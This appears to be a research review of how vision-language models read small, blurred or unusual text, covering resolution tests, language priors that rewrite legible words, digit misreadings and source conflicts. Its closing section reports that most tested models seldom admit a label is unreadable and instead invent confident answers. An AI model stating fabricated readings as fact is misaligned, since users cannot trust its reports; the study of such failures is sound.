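Vohra and Xu measured the smallest text that a model could read. Each image showed a random five-character code on a plain gray background, with a red ring marking its position. The codes left out look-alikes such as O and 0 and gave the model no context to guess from. Vohra and Xu tested 20 codes for each combination of ten text heights, from 4 to 128 pixels, and four background sizes, from 1,024 by 768 to 8,000 by 6,000 pixels.

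On the smallest background, all seven models could read half the codes at a height of 6 pixels or less. The services shrank images with larger backgrounds, and the text in them had to be taller to be read as accurately. On the largest background, the required height rose from 4.2 pixels to 12.0 for Claude Sonnet 5.5 and from 4.2 to 13.2 for Gemini 3.8 Flash at its default token budget. To check that shrinking was the cause, Vohra and Xu also applied the limits of older Claude models, which keep 1.74 times fewer pixels along each side. The required height should then have grown by the same factor. On the largest background the growth was close to that, at 1.73 times for Claude Haiku 5.5 and 1.78 for Sonnet, but on the next smaller background it was only about 1.55 for both.

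Getting half of the five-character codes fully right is a low standard for reading figures. If errors in the characters are independent, a model at that level reads about 87 percent of single characters correctly, since 0.87⁵ is roughly 0.5, and would misread about one digit in eight. This is also a best case, because the print was sharp and the position was marked.

Real footage is much harder. For *Hawkeye*, Tang and Shin (2026) recruited 244 people to photograph or film everyday objects with text on them. For the videos, participants started close and walked backwards for about eight seconds, so the median height of the text fell from 28 pixels to 11. The sharp first frame supplied the correct transcript for up to six frames from the same video. The 1,413 usable videos gave 8,398 frames. Tang and Shin scored each transcript on how many words it shared with the correct one, ignoring order.

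The models' scores began to fall at a text height of about 20 pixels. Most of the same models still read at least 90 percent of the characters correctly at about 5 pixels on eye charts that Tang and Shin generated digitally. Damage to the image is not the only reason for this fourfold difference, because crowded packaging differs from an eye chart in other ways, and the heights in the later frames are estimates based on how much the object had shrunk. Still, the difference shows that height in pixels doesn't guarantee legibility. Motion, poor focus and video compression can leave a character 15 pixels tall with no more usable detail than a sharp one 5 pixels tall.

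The digit in the photographed page example was between 6 and 20 pixels tall. Most current models could read a sharp image of it even at 6 pixels. In footage like Tang and Shin's, however, the models they tested had begun to lose words across this whole range. Only about a fifth of their videos showed books, magazines or paper, so the 20-pixel threshold may not hold exactly for documents.

Dedicated OCR programs did worse than the VLMs. Google's text recognition service scored 0.82 out of 1 on the sharp first frames, compared with 0.89 for a 4-billion-parameter VLM that Tang and Shin had trained for the task. Over all frames, the same VLM scored 0.73, while two open OCR programs, EasyOCR and Tesseract, scored 0.30 and 0.16.

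Models can also misread undamaged text when it is too small or its font is unusual. In the preliminary experiments for *VISTA-Bench*, two open VLMs answered questions shown as images in 9, 16, 32, 48 and 64-point type. Accuracy was lowest at 9 points and highest at 32 to 48. Larger type brought no further gain, which the paper attributes to the extra line breaks. Qwen3-VL-8B answered 76.0 percent of the exam questions in the MMLU benchmark correctly from ordinary text, 68.5 percent from an image in 16-point Arial and 64.5 percent when the font imitated handwriting. *Reading, Not Thinking* found a far larger effect, with a difference of up to 47 percentage points between fonts and the worst results for handwriting. The two tests used different handwriting fonts and different sets of models, so neither figure is a general estimate of how much handwriting reduces accuracy.

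Accuracy does not decline evenly as resolution falls. Most models in *Reading, Not Thinking* kept their accuracy down to half the original resolution and then lost it quickly. Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Res-Bench*, took 1,200 questions about images and produced each image at 12 sizes, from 112 to 1,344 pixels on the long side. They tested eight models, all now outdated:

| Model | 112 pixels | 448 pixels | 896 pixels | 1,344 pixels |
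|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 42.3% | 51.0% | 54.8% | 56.7% |
| Qwen2.5-VL | 36.2% | 53.2% | 59.8% | 59.9% |
| LLaVA-OneVision | 42.0% | 51.5% | 53.7% | 53.8% |

Qwen2.5-VL processes an image at its original resolution, while LLaVA-OneVision divides large images into tiles and adds a small overview. Li and colleagues found that, across the models they compared, those that kept the original resolution gained more from sharp images and lost more on tiny ones.

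The curves are almost flat beyond about 900 pixels, but this is unsafe to rely on for documents, because only 200 of the questions tested text recognition and many of the others need only the outline of an object. A 7-point digit on a full A4 page is about 7 pixels tall at an image size of 896 pixels, and less than one pixel tall at 112. GPT-4o still answered 42 percent of the questions at the smallest size, which shows how little of the benchmark depends on small print.

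### Detail that reaches the model but not the answer

If a person can't read the digit in the resized image, even after enlarging it on a screen, the pixels probably no longer contain the detail. A model that still gives the right digit has most likely inferred it from context. If a person can read the digit but the model can't, the detail is lost later, in the encoder, the connector or the language model.

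A probe is a small classifier that researchers train to recognize something from a network's internal vectors. The *OCRia-1 Technical Report* used probes to identify characters from a page's vectors while reducing the number of image tokens. The probe was right 82 percent of the time with 3,796 tokens per page, 40 percent with 1,024, 22 percent with 400, and 11 percent with 144. Chance is about 9 percent. Most of the loss came from the resolution that the encoder received, and the connector weakened small text further. The report concludes that reading fine text depends more on the number of tokens per character than on the detail in the pixels.

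If that is right, enlarging an image before sending it could help even though it adds no information, because each character would then spread over more tokens. Tang and Shin's results are compatible with this. They trained two sizes of Qwen3-VL on their blurry frames, and on text up to 20 pixels tall the trained versions gained 14.2 and 9.9 points over the originals. But in that comparison they enlarged every image threefold for the trained models and not for the originals, so it is unclear how much of the gain came from the training and how much from the enlargement.

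A second approach tries to rebuild the image from the visual tokens. *The Vision Encoder as a Privacy Boundary* (2026) used this to test whether someone who intercepted the tokens could recover a secret code printed on a page. With tokens from Qwen3-VL and InternVL, the reconstruction located the area containing the code but recovered none of the 24 codes exactly. With Fuyu, which has no separate encoder and feeds image patches almost directly to the language model, it recovered 22.

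According to the study, this means that the encoder strips out the strokes of the characters. But the tokens can still carry the characters' identity, since Qwen3-VL's language model reads print from tokens of the same kind. An encoder can record that an area contains an "8" without keeping the shape needed to redraw it. *Using OCR Heads to Verbalize Image Semantics* (2026) supports this view with evidence that visual tokens already carry information in a language-like form when they enter the language model. This could be a drawback for a damaged page. If the encoder has turned an ambiguous shape into something close to an "8", the language model cannot check it because it has no access to the pixels.

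Character information must also be in a form that the language model can use. When the OCRia-1 developers retrained only the connector, the probe's accuracy rose by 8 points, showing that the tokens held more information about the characters' identity. But the model's score on olmOCR-bench, a test of document transcription, fell from 71.0 to 48.0.

Vohra and Xu's eye exam gives another hint that characters are lost inside the model. Qwen3.8-27B received the three smaller backgrounds without shrinking, so a code of a given height had exactly the same pixels on each. Yet the height needed to read it rose from 5.4 to 9.0 pixels as the empty gray area around the code grew. The experiment does not show whether the encoder or the language model was responsible.

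The route that text takes through the language model also varies. *Where Vision Becomes Text* (2026), as summarized in *Don't Look at the Numbers* (2026), located text-reading information in the middle layers of Qwen3-VL but the early layers of Phi-4 and InternVL. *Where Vision Becomes Text* links the difference to how the models receive their visual tokens. Phi-4 and InternVL receive them once, at the input. Qwen3-VL uses a design called DeepStack, which adds more visual information at deeper layers. In Qwen3-VL, this information consists of features from intermediate stages of the encoder.

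In principle, those extra features could compensate for poor input tokens. Du, Nian and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Interpreting DeepStack-Style Vision-Language Models* by degrading an image for both routes, then restoring the clean version for the deeper layers only. On a task about the direction of stripes, blur lowered accuracy by 50 points in both the 8- and 32-billion-parameter versions of Qwen3-VL. Clean features in the deeper layers recovered 48 points in the larger model and 8 in the smaller one.

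Giving the deeper layers features from a clean image did almost nothing for text, so these two models depended on the tokens at the input for reading. On questions about short printed text, lower resolution cut the larger model's score from 100 to 50 percent, and the clean features recovered none of the loss in one of the answer formats. Du and colleagues also shrank pages from DocVQA, a benchmark of questions about document pages, to 180 pixels on the long side. Scores fell by 0.52 and 0.46 on a scale from 0 to 1, and the clean features restored at most 0.03. At that size a 7-point digit on an A4 page is only 1.5 pixels tall, so the test is weak evidence about milder damage.

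Tang and Shin's comparison of trained and original models suggests that a language model may simply skip small text, even when its tokens contain enough detail to read it. They gave both the same enlarged images and recorded which areas each model's attention favored as it wrote its transcript. The trained models did not cover more of the regions that a text detector had found. When the text was small, they directed about 6 percentage points less of their attention to those regions, which were mostly large print, and more to fine print that the original models tended to skip. On the benchmark as a whole, the original 4-billion-parameter model misread 19 percent of the words and left out 24 percent.

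## How the language model fills in what the image does not show

When the visual tokens leave a character uncertain, the language prior has more influence on what the model writes. It repairs many damaged words, but it can also replace unusual words that really are on the page.

### Evidence and expectation

Bayes' rule, the standard formula for combining evidence with prior belief, describes how an ideal reader would use both:

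P(text | image) ∝ P(image | text) × P(text)

P(text), the expectation, is how probable a wording is before the reader looks at the page. P(image | text), the visual evidence, is how probable this image would be if the page carried that wording. The sign ∝ means "proportional to". The reader multiplies the two numbers for each possible wording, then scales the results so they add up to 1.

Suppose a rental agreement says "The tenant will pay the rest by 1 May", and the reader is choosing between "rest" and "rent". After "the tenant will pay the", "rent" is much more common, say 95 percent against 5. The words differ only in the s and n, which have the same height and a similar width. On a sharp page, the image might be 1,000 times as probable if the word is "rest" as if it is "rent". On a blurred page, it might be only three times as probable.

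| | Sharp page | Blurred page |
|---|---|---|
| Visual evidence, "rest" to "rent" | 1,000 to 1 | 3 to 1 |
| Expectation, "rest" to "rent" | 1 to 19 | 1 to 19 |
| Combined | 53 to 1 | 1 to 6.3 |
| Probability of "rest" | 98% | 14% |

The blurred image still favors the printed word, but too weakly to outweigh the expectation of "rent", so the reader writes "rent". This happens when the visual evidence for the printed word falls below 19 to 1. If both words had been equally common, the reader would have chosen correctly from the same image.

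This is a sensible way to read. If the 95 percent is accurate, 86 percent of pages that look like this one do say "rent", and a reader who went by the shapes alone would misread all of those. The drawback is that it leads to mistakes on pages that say something unusual.

The numbers are invented, and a VLM doesn't calculate the two factors separately. It produces a probability for each possible next token directly, and it may not weigh the image correctly against its expectations or adjust the balance as the blur gets worse. *MonkeyOCRv2* (2026) provides some evidence that the balance does change. It compares how accurately a model recognizes coherent and scrambled text, and finds that the gap widens as the image degrades, as the formula would predict. It also warns that the gap isn't a full measure of the language prior, because scrambled text is also unlike anything in the model's training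 data.

### Words, digits and omissions

A model can misread a document by replacing a word with a more likely one, replacing one digit with another, or leaving a word out. Its predictions about the text play a different role in each kind of error.

Context often narrows an unclear word to a few candidates, and the model picks one that fits the sentence. It may misread "rest" as "rent," for example.

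Context rarely settles a digit. In "toner at 486.00", the words before the number suggest a price but give almost no clue to its second digit. If 8 and 3 are equally likely from context and the blurred shape is three times as probable for an 8, even an ideal reader, who picks 8, has a 25 percent chance of being wrong. Exceptions include recent years, which begin with 20, and bills, whose items have to add up to the total. Values in adjacent cells are often similar, so a model that has learned this from many tables may lean toward a number like the one beside it. This is Yang and colleagues' untested explanation for the misread 11.8. A wrong digit is also harder to notice than a misspelled word, because any string of digits is a valid number.

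A VLM's expectations about language do little to stop it from dropping a word when the sentence is grammatical both with and without it. "Which sector had the largest decrease", for example, is also grammatical without "largest". A blurred word still leaves a gray shape on the page, from which an ideal reader would know that something was there, but nothing forces a VLM to account for every dark area of the image as it writes.

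In *Reading or Guessing?*, Karamolegkou, Angleraud and colleagues (2026) counted substitutions and omissions separately on 90 scanned pages of Ancient Greek. Their figures imply that, in every 1,000 words, five open VLMs replaced between 3 and 24 with a clearly different word and left out between 7 and 19. Kraken, a conventional OCR program trained on similar editions, replaced about 9 and left out about 11, so conventional OCR can make both errors too. They counted a word as clearly different only if more than two letters had changed. Reading "rest" as "rent" would have counted as a confusion of characters, a much larger category.

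A small VLM that Tang and Shin tested left out more words than it misread on blurry video frames, too. A test that counts only misread words would miss most of its errors.

### Altered text on a legible page

A test of the prior needs text that is easy to see but unlikely. Lee, Ak and colleagues (2026) built such a benchmark, FaithC4, in *Do VLMs Read or Rewrite?* and released it in July 2026. They took 1,455 single-page texts from a web crawl (500 English, 500 Chinese and 455 Korean), changed about 5 percent of the characters, and rendered the results as clean pages in 9-point type. One version scrambled the letters inside some words ("standard" became "sdanartd"), one replaced them with random letters ("xkpmewqi"), and one used letters of similar shape ("stsndord"). The Chinese pages had only the second and third kinds of change because Chinese has no spaces between words. The correct transcript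 is whatever the page shows, so a model that writes "standard" has replaced legible print with a more likely word.

Lee and colleagues tested eight general VLMs, five VLMs specialized for OCR and two conventional OCR programs. The general VLMs received a plain request to extract the text, with no mention of odd spellings. Word error rate counts wrong, missing and extra words. On English pages, the alterations raised it by at most 0.72 percentage points for the conventional programs, 0.10 to 3.42 points for the specialized VLMs and up to 6.90 points for the general ones.

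They then sorted the errors on scrambled words. The share that restored the original spelling ranged from 0 percent for Gemini-3-Flash and both conventional programs to 58.63 percent for olmOCR-2-7B. The paper describes these figures as shares of all altered words, but they appear to be shares of the errors. The four categories add up to 100 percent with no place for a correct transcription, and olmOCR got only 4.81 percent of the scrambled words wrong. Multiplying the two rates gives the share of scrambled words that each system rewrote:

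| System | Scrambled words wrong | Share of those errors that restored the original | Scrambled words rewritten | Errors on other words, clean page → scrambled page |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tesseract | 0.69% | 0% | 0% | 0.40% → 0.57% |
| Gemini-3-Flash | 0.60% | 0% | 0% | 0.35% → 0.41% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 3.37% | 24.0% | 0.8% | 0.73% → 2.45% |
| Qwen3.5-4B | 3.00% | 27.4% | 0.8% | 0.35% → 2.18% |
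| Qwen3-VL-4B | 3.95% | 31.3% | 1.2% | 0.40% → 2.93% |
| olmOCR-2-7B | 4.81% | 58.6% | 2.8% | 0.42% → 3.76% |
| InternVL3.5-4B | 10.40% | 46.4% | 4.8% | 1.34% → 7.89% |

On this count InternVL rewrote more words than olmOCR, because it made more errors overall.

Lee and colleagues attribute the differences between types of system to the strength of their language priors. Gemini-3-Flash is hard to explain this way, since a general VLM should have a strong prior. Perhaps it reads clean print so well that the prior does not affect the output, as on the sharp page in the rental example. Larger models did not consistently do worse either. Averaged over the three alterations, the word error rate rose by 0.94 points for the 2-billion-parameter version of Qwen3-VL, 1.92 for the 4-billion version and about 1.4 for the 8- and 30-billion versions.

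The last column of the table shows errors spreading to unaltered words. The error rate on these words rose more than sevenfold for Qwen3-VL-4B and almost ninefold for olmOCR. Unaltered words outnumber scrambled ones by about 13 to 1, so they account for roughly nine in ten of the VLMs' wrong words on these pages. If errors do spread this way, a scrambled word in one paragraph can make the model misread an ordinary, legible word in another.

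But part of the spread may come from the scoring. In a separate test, Lee and colleagues highlighted one word per page and asked Qwen3-VL-4B to read only that word. It copied 96.4 percent of the unaltered words exactly but only 69.2 percent of the scrambled ones. On full pages, it was scored as getting about 96 percent of the scrambled words right. A scoring program has to match each word of the transcript to a word on the page. If it sometimes attributed an error on a scrambled word to a neighboring word, the reported spread would be too large and the rewriting rates too low.

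The test with highlighted words also shows an effect of length. Qwen3-VL-4B restored the original spelling of 4.9 percent of all scrambled words:

| Letters in the word | Restored to the original spelling |
|---|---|
| 4 | 7.6% |
| 5 | 8.3% |
| 6 | 10.0% |
| 7 | 3.2% |
| 8 or more | 0% |

Lee and colleagues describe this as a sharp cutoff, but it depends on only 20 rewritten words. None of the 138 long words were rewritten, but the true rate for long words could still be about 2 percent. The general pattern makes sense because scrambling a long word usually disrupts it more and leaves less for the model to recognize. Many decisive words, such as "most", "least" and "only", are in the length range with the highest rewriting rates. The test altered only words of four letters or more, so it did not include "not".

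The model never restored a word whose letters were random, because it had no recognizable word to restore. The same is usually true of digits. But it still copied only 76.2 percent of the random strings exactly. Without an expected word, the model avoids one cause of error but also loses a source of help in reading the characters.

In one early layer, Qwen3-VL-4B gave the image area of a scrambled word about twice as much attention as the same word spelled correctly, so the scrambling registered inside the model. Lee and colleagues conclude that rewriting depends instead on how far the alteration moves the model's internal vectors. They compared each page's final-layer vector with the vector for the unaltered version, and 19 of the 20 rewritten words were in the quarter that had moved least. This is weaker evidence of a cause than it seems, because the final layer leads directly to the first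 token of the answer. A model that is about to write "standard" will have a vector close to the one for "standard", whatever led it there.

About 4 percent of the model's answers were unrelated to either spelling. Most were prominent words from elsewhere on the page, such as "keto" in place of "health" in a list of diet audiobooks. The rate was 2.8 percent for unaltered words, so the alterations explain only a small part of the 4 percent.

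FaithC4 never alters numbers, but Lee and colleagues also tested product codes on 150 real documents. Each code has ten characters, such as B0CNSR37BD, that cannot be predicted from context. Five small VLMs that searched the page images directly had a median F1 score of 68.6 percent. F1 combines the share of codes found with the share of answers that were correct. When an OCR system transcribed the page first and Claude Sonnet 4.5 picked out the codes, the median was 93.5 percent. That comparison favors transcription because Claude Sonnet 4.5 is a much stronger model than the small VLMs. The differences among the small VLMs are more informative. Qwen3.5-4B scored 93.8 percent and Qwen3-VL-4B only 35.3 percent, although their error rates on ordinary clean text were almost the same.

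All the text in FaithC4 is sharp. Lee and colleagues contrast it with the benchmark KIE-HVQA, which hides characters with blur and other damage. FaithC4 shows that a model's prior can override text the model can see, but it does not measure how much more often this happens in photographs.

### How far an error depends on the image

A wrong word that fits its sentence seems to come from the model's predictions, but it could also come from misread letters. Karamolegkou and colleagues tried to distinguish these causes in Ancient Greek and Arabic. They compared the five VLMs with Kraken and Tesseract on the 90 Greek pages and 3,197 lines from Arabic books.

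Neither the VLMs nor the conventional OCR engines were consistently more accurate. Kraken had the lowest median character error rate in Arabic, at 3.1 percent, and tied with one VLM for the lowest in Greek, at 4.1 percent. Tesseract had the highest rate in Arabic, at 24.6 percent. But when the systems misread the letters of an Arabic word, the VLMs produced a real word more often, 44.5 percent of the time, compared with 21.9 percent for Kraken and 34.3 percent for Tesseract.

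They also rendered altered text, as Lee and colleagues did. Shuffling whole words hardly affected accuracy. Under the strongest alteration of the letters, the VLMs' median character error rate rose by between 12.6 and 42.5 points in Greek and between 10.6 and 26.2 points in Arabic, compared with between 2.5 and 6.1 points across both languages for Kraken and Tesseract. The VLMs therefore seem to rely much more on familiar spellings than on familiar sentences, although they may simply read strange letter sequences less accurately rather than turn them back into real words.

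To test individual errors, Karamolegkou and colleagues calculated what they call image gain. For each token t that the model had written, they compared its probability with and without the image:

gain(t) = log p(t | image, prompt) − log p(t | prompt)

Both calculations also include the text the model had already written. In terms of Bayes' rule, the gain is the contribution of the visual evidence. A gain of zero means the token was just as probable without the page, so the model's expectation was enough to produce it.

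In Greek, when olmOCR replaced one word with another, the median gain was 0.17, so the image made the wrong token only about 1.2 times as probable. For smaller confusions, such as a wrong accent, the median was 1.40. Qwen3-VL-8B showed the reverse pattern, with a median of 1.97 for wrong words, which the image made about seven times as probable, and 1.30 for smaller confusions. These differences also held within individual pages. Both models produced fluent wrong words, but olmOCR's came mostly from expectation, while the image pushed Qwen3-VL-8B toward its wrong words.

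In Arabic, wrong words had a lower median image gain than smaller confusions in all three models with usable data, but Karamolegkou and colleagues report this without a statistical test. The three models also have similar architectures. Even so, the Greek results are a reason not to blame the prior for every plausible misreading. Nobody outside OpenAI can calculate image gain for GPT-5.4's errors on simulated photos unless they have access to the model's probabilities for the full answer, both with and without the image.

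### When the image and the text disagree

Unlike the experiments above, Ghosh, Gupta and Wang (2026), in *Which Source Wins?*, made the image worse in steps to see whether the model came to rely on it less, using written text as the alternative source. In one setting, the model received an image of one arithmetic problem and the text of another, with different answers. In the other, which had 229 cases, it received a chart and a short report that supported different answers to the same question. Ghosh and colleagues then damaged one source and left the other clean. The heaviest image damage combined blur with a radius of three pixels, Gaussian noise with σ = 25 and reduced contrast. The heaviest text damage deleted or replaced about 35 percent of the characters.

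They measured the model's preference as

m = log p(a_T) / |a_T| − log p(a_I) / |a_I|

where a_T is the answer that the text supports, a_I is the answer that the image supports, and the bars give the number of tokens in each. The following figures show how far the median preference moved toward the clean source under the heaviest damage, for three of the six open models:

| Model | Arithmetic, image damaged | Arithmetic, text damaged | Charts, image damaged | Charts, report damaged |
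|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 0.86 | 1.01 | 3.24 | 1.78 |
| Idefics3-8B | 0.75 | 4.84 | 7.38 | 4.48 |
| LLaVA-OneVision-7B | 0.02 | 1.98 | 2.75 | 1.51 |

An increase of 3.24 means that the balance moved toward the text's answer by a factor of about 25 per token. The models generally shifted away from the damaged source, as they should, but by very different amounts. With arithmetic, five of the six models shifted more when the text was damaged than when the image was, and LLaVA-OneVision barely shifted when the image was damaged. With charts, all six shifted more when the image was damaged.

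The reversal remained when Ghosh and colleagues allowed for how much each kind of damage reduced accuracy, and when they replaced the charts with images of tables. Its cause is unclear because the two settings differ in several ways. For example, the report states the number outright, but the model has to find it in the chart or table.

GPT-5.6-Luna and Gemini-3.5-Flash behaved like the open models on charts. GPT-5.6-Luna followed the report in only 3.5 percent of its classifiable answers under light damage, but much more often once the damage was moderate or heavy. The rental example would lead us to expect this sudden switch when the visual evidence becomes weaker than the competing source.

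The competing source here was text in the prompt, not an expectation learned in training. In the closest everyday case, a user attaches a poor photo of an invoice to an email that gives a different amount. The model may take the amount from the email, even though damage to the photo doesn't make the email more likely to be correct.

### When the prior recovers damaged words

FaithC4 and the altered Greek and Arabic pages can only show errors that the language prior causes, because the correct answer is always the less likely spelling. Most words in real documents are the likely ones, so the prior can also help restore text lost to damage.

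Tang and Shin built a model around this idea, which they describe as using context to read illegible text. It read blurry frames far more accurately than EasyOCR and Tesseract, which shows that VLMs can read damaged text that some conventional programs miss. The comparison doesn't show how much of the advantage comes from the prior, because the model had also trained on blurry images. *When Low CER is Not Enough* (2026) notes that context has often helped VLMs cope with new kinds of documents, but may be a liability on badly degraded historical pages, where a low character error rate can hide serious mistakes.

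Newer conventional programs are also much stronger than Tesseract. *PP-OCRv6* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) compares five large VLMs with Baidu's latest OCR program, which has at most 34.5 million parameters. A VLM won in only one of 15 categories, handwritten English, where shapes are ambiguous and context is useful. Qwen3-VL-235B recognized 73.2 percent of those samples and Gemini-3.1-Pro 73.0, against 67.8 for the best version of PP-OCRv6. PP-OCRv6 led by 82.5 percent to 73.8 on text from screens, and by 83.2 to 74.9 overall. Zhang and colleagues work for Baidu and used its own test images, so an independent comparison could turn out differently.

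They also tested how often each system produced text that was not in the image. PP-OCRv6 gave correct output in 93.2 percent of cases, while the four VLMs in this test did so in 72.6 to 85.0 percent. In the published examples, the VLMs corrected misspellings and removed repeated letters, while PP-OCRv6 copied them.

Zhang and colleagues explain this by noting that PP-OCRv6 predicts all the characters of a line in parallel from the image, so no character depends on earlier ones. The program still benefits from some knowledge of likely text. During training, a second component predicts the text one character at a time and acts as what they call "an implicit language model". They remove it before use, but training with it raised accuracy from 79.1 to 80.2 percent in one comparison.

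The language model helps least where context gives little indication of the right character. In the benchmark's category for easily confused characters, PP-OCRv6 recognized 64.9 percent of the samples, while the best VLM recognized 56.1 percent.

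## Why a misreading produces a coherent answer without a warning

A model that misreads the question or table on a page can still reason correctly from what it read. Its argument is then valid, because the conclusion follows from the premises, but unsound, because a premise is false. The answer is coherent because every step follows from the misread version, and it comes without a warning because no step compares that version with the page. GPT-5.4's errors on two simulated photos fit this description. It misread a digit of the table in one, and may have missed the word "largest" in the question in the other.

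### Words that change the task

A superlative such as "highest" or "lowest" tells the model to pick from the rows that meet the question's other conditions. If the model misses that word, the filtering doesn't change, so its written steps can be identical until the last one, where it lists every qualifying row instead of picking the highest or lowest. If only one row qualifies, the answer is the same.

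Other short words have similar power. Take an invented table of three delivery depots:

| Depot | Parcels | Late parcels | Drivers |
|---|---|---|---|
| North | 1,200 | 60 | 10 |
| East | 900 | 20 | 6 |
| South | 1,500 | 45 | 15 |

Damage to one or two words changes the answers as follows:

| Question | Words lost | Correct answer | Answer without them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Which depots did not handle over 1,000 parcels? | not | East | North and South |
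| How many parcels did all depots except South handle? | except South | 2,100 | 3,600 |
| Which depots had at least 45 late parcels? | at least | North and South | South |
| Which depot handled the most parcels per driver? | per driver | East | South |

Each shortened question is grammatical and has a definite answer in the table, so nothing prompts the model to recheck the image. "Except" and "per" are slightly safer than "not", because losing either one alone leaves a broken phrase such as "all depots South". But a patch of glare can easily cover a neighboring word too, which can make the question grammatical again.

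### One digit in a comparison

GPT-5.4 compared 15.2 with 11.8 after misreading the second number as 15.8. Nine wrong digits are possible in each place of 11.8, and their effect depends on the place:

| Digit misread | Wrong digits that reverse the comparison | Count |
|---|---|---|
| Tens | 2 to 9 | 8 of 9 |
| Ones | 5 to 9 | 5 of 9 |
| Tenths | none | 0 of 9 |

Of the 27 ways to misread a single digit of 11.8, 13 make it larger than 15.2. Only three single-digit errors in 15.2 (05.2, 10.2 and 11.2) bring it below 11.8. A wrong tenths digit can't reverse the order, because it changes a number by at most 0.9 and the gap is 3.4. It could if the women's value were 15.1 instead of 11.8.

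The comparison only selects a row. The answer, 22.9, comes from another cell, where any wrong digit makes the answer wrong. The other three values for high unemployment do not affect the answer. Of the 162 possible single-digit errors across all six values, 43 change the answer: 27 in the answer cell, 13 in 11.8 and three in 15.2.

These counts unrealistically treat every wrong digit as equally likely. Blur makes a 1 look more like a 7 than a 3, and misreading 11.8 as 17.8 reverses the comparison, while misreading it as 13.8 does not. Losing the decimal point, which turns 11.8 into 118, also reverses it.

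The harm therefore depends on where errors fall as well as how many there are. *Reading, Not Thinking* compared the word error rates of models' transcripts with the models' accuracy on the same tasks when given as images, and found a correlation of only 0.238. The paper suggests that a few critical words or symbols may matter more than overall transcription quality. This correlation is weak evidence for that, because it pools tasks of very different difficulty, and a model can fail a hard task even after reading it perfectly.

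### Why rereading the reasoning rarely helps

Someone checking a model's written reasoning usually compares each step with the ones before it. "15.2 is lower than 15.8" passes that check because it is true, but the model misread 15.8, and the checker can discover that only by looking at the page. Asking the same model to check its work may not help, because it would start from the same visual tokens and its earlier misreading would still be in its context.

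Some reading failures are easy to notice. Karamolegkou and colleagues found that VLMs reading scanned books repeated text over and over, inserted formatting code and switched to the wrong script. A changed digit or a missing adjective gives the reader no such sign of an error.

A misreading can be detected when the page contains the same information twice. Suppose an invoice lists charges of 486.00, 436.00 and 510.00 and a total of 1,432.00. A model that reads the second charge as 496.00 will get a sum of 1,492.00, which is 60 too high. The mismatch shows that there is an error, but not which number is wrong. The 9 in 496 could be a misread 3, the 8 in 486 could be a misread 2, or the 3 in the total could be a misread 9. Finding the error requires another look at the page.

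Checking for impossible values is a weaker safeguard. A date of 31 June or a probability of 118 percent should make a model stop, but all 13 single-digit errors that reverse the comparison above produce possible percentages. Questions contain even less redundancy than tables. The singular in "which sector" may hint that a list of two sectors is wrong, but most questions state each condition only once.

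### Dropping a condition without misreading it

The model must also carry out such checks, and it may do less of this work when it receives an image. *Reading, Not Thinking* argues that VLMs do worse on text in images mainly because they reason less, not because they fail to read it. This is an alternative explanation for a missing condition, since a model that skips steps can ignore a word it has read correctly.

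The paper tested seven VLMs on seven benchmarks, supplying the same content as text, as an image, and in modes that add a transcription step. The clearest results come from GSM8K, a set of grade-school math problems. In the last column, the model first transcribed the image, then solved the problem from its own transcript:

| Model | Text | Image | Own transcript |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 93.6% | 30.7% | 94.8% |
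| InternVL3-8B | 78.0% | 42.5% | 87.9% |
| GPT-5.2 | 95.8% | 96.5% | 68.2% |

The first two models could evidently read the images, because their own transcripts were good enough to restore their accuracy. But they responded differently to images than to text. Qwen3-VL-8B averaged 618 characters per response when given text and only 32 when given an image, which is too few for step-by-step working.

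The researchers also sorted 4,195 errors into categories that GPT-5.2 had proposed and people had reviewed. Calculation errors rose from 11.1 percent of errors with text to 16.7 percent with images, and format errors rose from 5.9 to 8.0 percent, while the shares of factual and reasoning errors barely changed. Writing out the steps prevents calculation errors in particular, so this pattern fits the paper's explanation. However, agreement between annotators was only moderate to substantial, with kappa values (agreement beyond chance, where 1 is perfect) between 0.57 and 0.69.

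The researchers also trained Qwen3-VL-8B on images of problems, using the reasoning it had written for the text versions as the target output. Its accuracy on GSM8K images rose from 30.7 to 92.7 percent, even though they left the image encoder unchanged. The researchers conclude that adapting the language model is the key. But training only the encoder raised accuracy to 85.3 percent, so the experiment does not clearly show which component is at fault.

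The explanation fits some models and material better than others. GPT-5.2 lost no accuracy on GSM8K when the whole problem was an image, but its accuracy fell to 85.1 percent when the instruction was text and the problem was an image. On Wikipedia pages, its accuracy was 71.7 percent from screenshots and 97.5 percent from text. On pages from scientific papers, almost every model did better from images than from text.

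Shorter reasoning could account for GPT-5.4's missing "largest", but not for the wrong number the model wrote down, 15.8. Image input alone also can't explain why accuracy falls from TableVista's screenshots to its simulated photos, because both are images. *Reading, Not Thinking* did not test blur, noise or photographs, so it is unclear whether damage to an image shortens reasoning further.

### Whether models notice that they cannot read

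A model could prevent much of the harm by reporting that a word or number is illegible. In *How Do VLMs Behave When Blind or Misled?*, Oamen, Osei and colleagues (2026) tested whether models do this in a simple case, where one label on a scientific figure was completely unreadable.

The researchers took 250 bar charts, line plots and pie charts from research papers, chose a label in each, faded it toward gray and blurred it heavily. Annotators confirmed 228 cases in which nothing else on the figure revealed the label, and 215 in which a viewer could work it out, for instance from the regular steps of an axis. Eight models then answered a question about the hidden label, with no hint that anyone had altered the figure. GPT-4o judged whether each answer mentioned that something was unreadable and, separately, whether it gave a specific label, since an answer could do both.

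The following figures show how often four of the models admitted uncertainty about a label that they could not have recovered:

| Model | Asked about the label | Asked to describe the figure |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 71% | 59% |
| Qwen3-VL-235B | 15% | 13% |
| GPT-5.2 | 8% | 23% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 7% | 3% |

Apart from Gemini, no model expressed uncertainty in more than 19 percent of cases when asked about the label. GPT-5.2 gave a specific label 96 percent of the time. In one chart, the hidden label was "Academic Funding" and GPT-5.2 answered "Customer Support", which appeared nowhere in the figure. Only 5 to 14 percent of the labels the eight models supplied in these cases were correct.

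When the rest of the figure did reveal the label, GPT-5.2 answered correctly 59 percent of the time and Gemini 66 percent. Filling gaps can therefore be useful, but the user needs to know when the model has done it. How well a model reads clean figures doesn't predict this. GPT-5.2 described undamaged figures slightly better than Gemini, scoring 91.6 out of 100 against 90.2.

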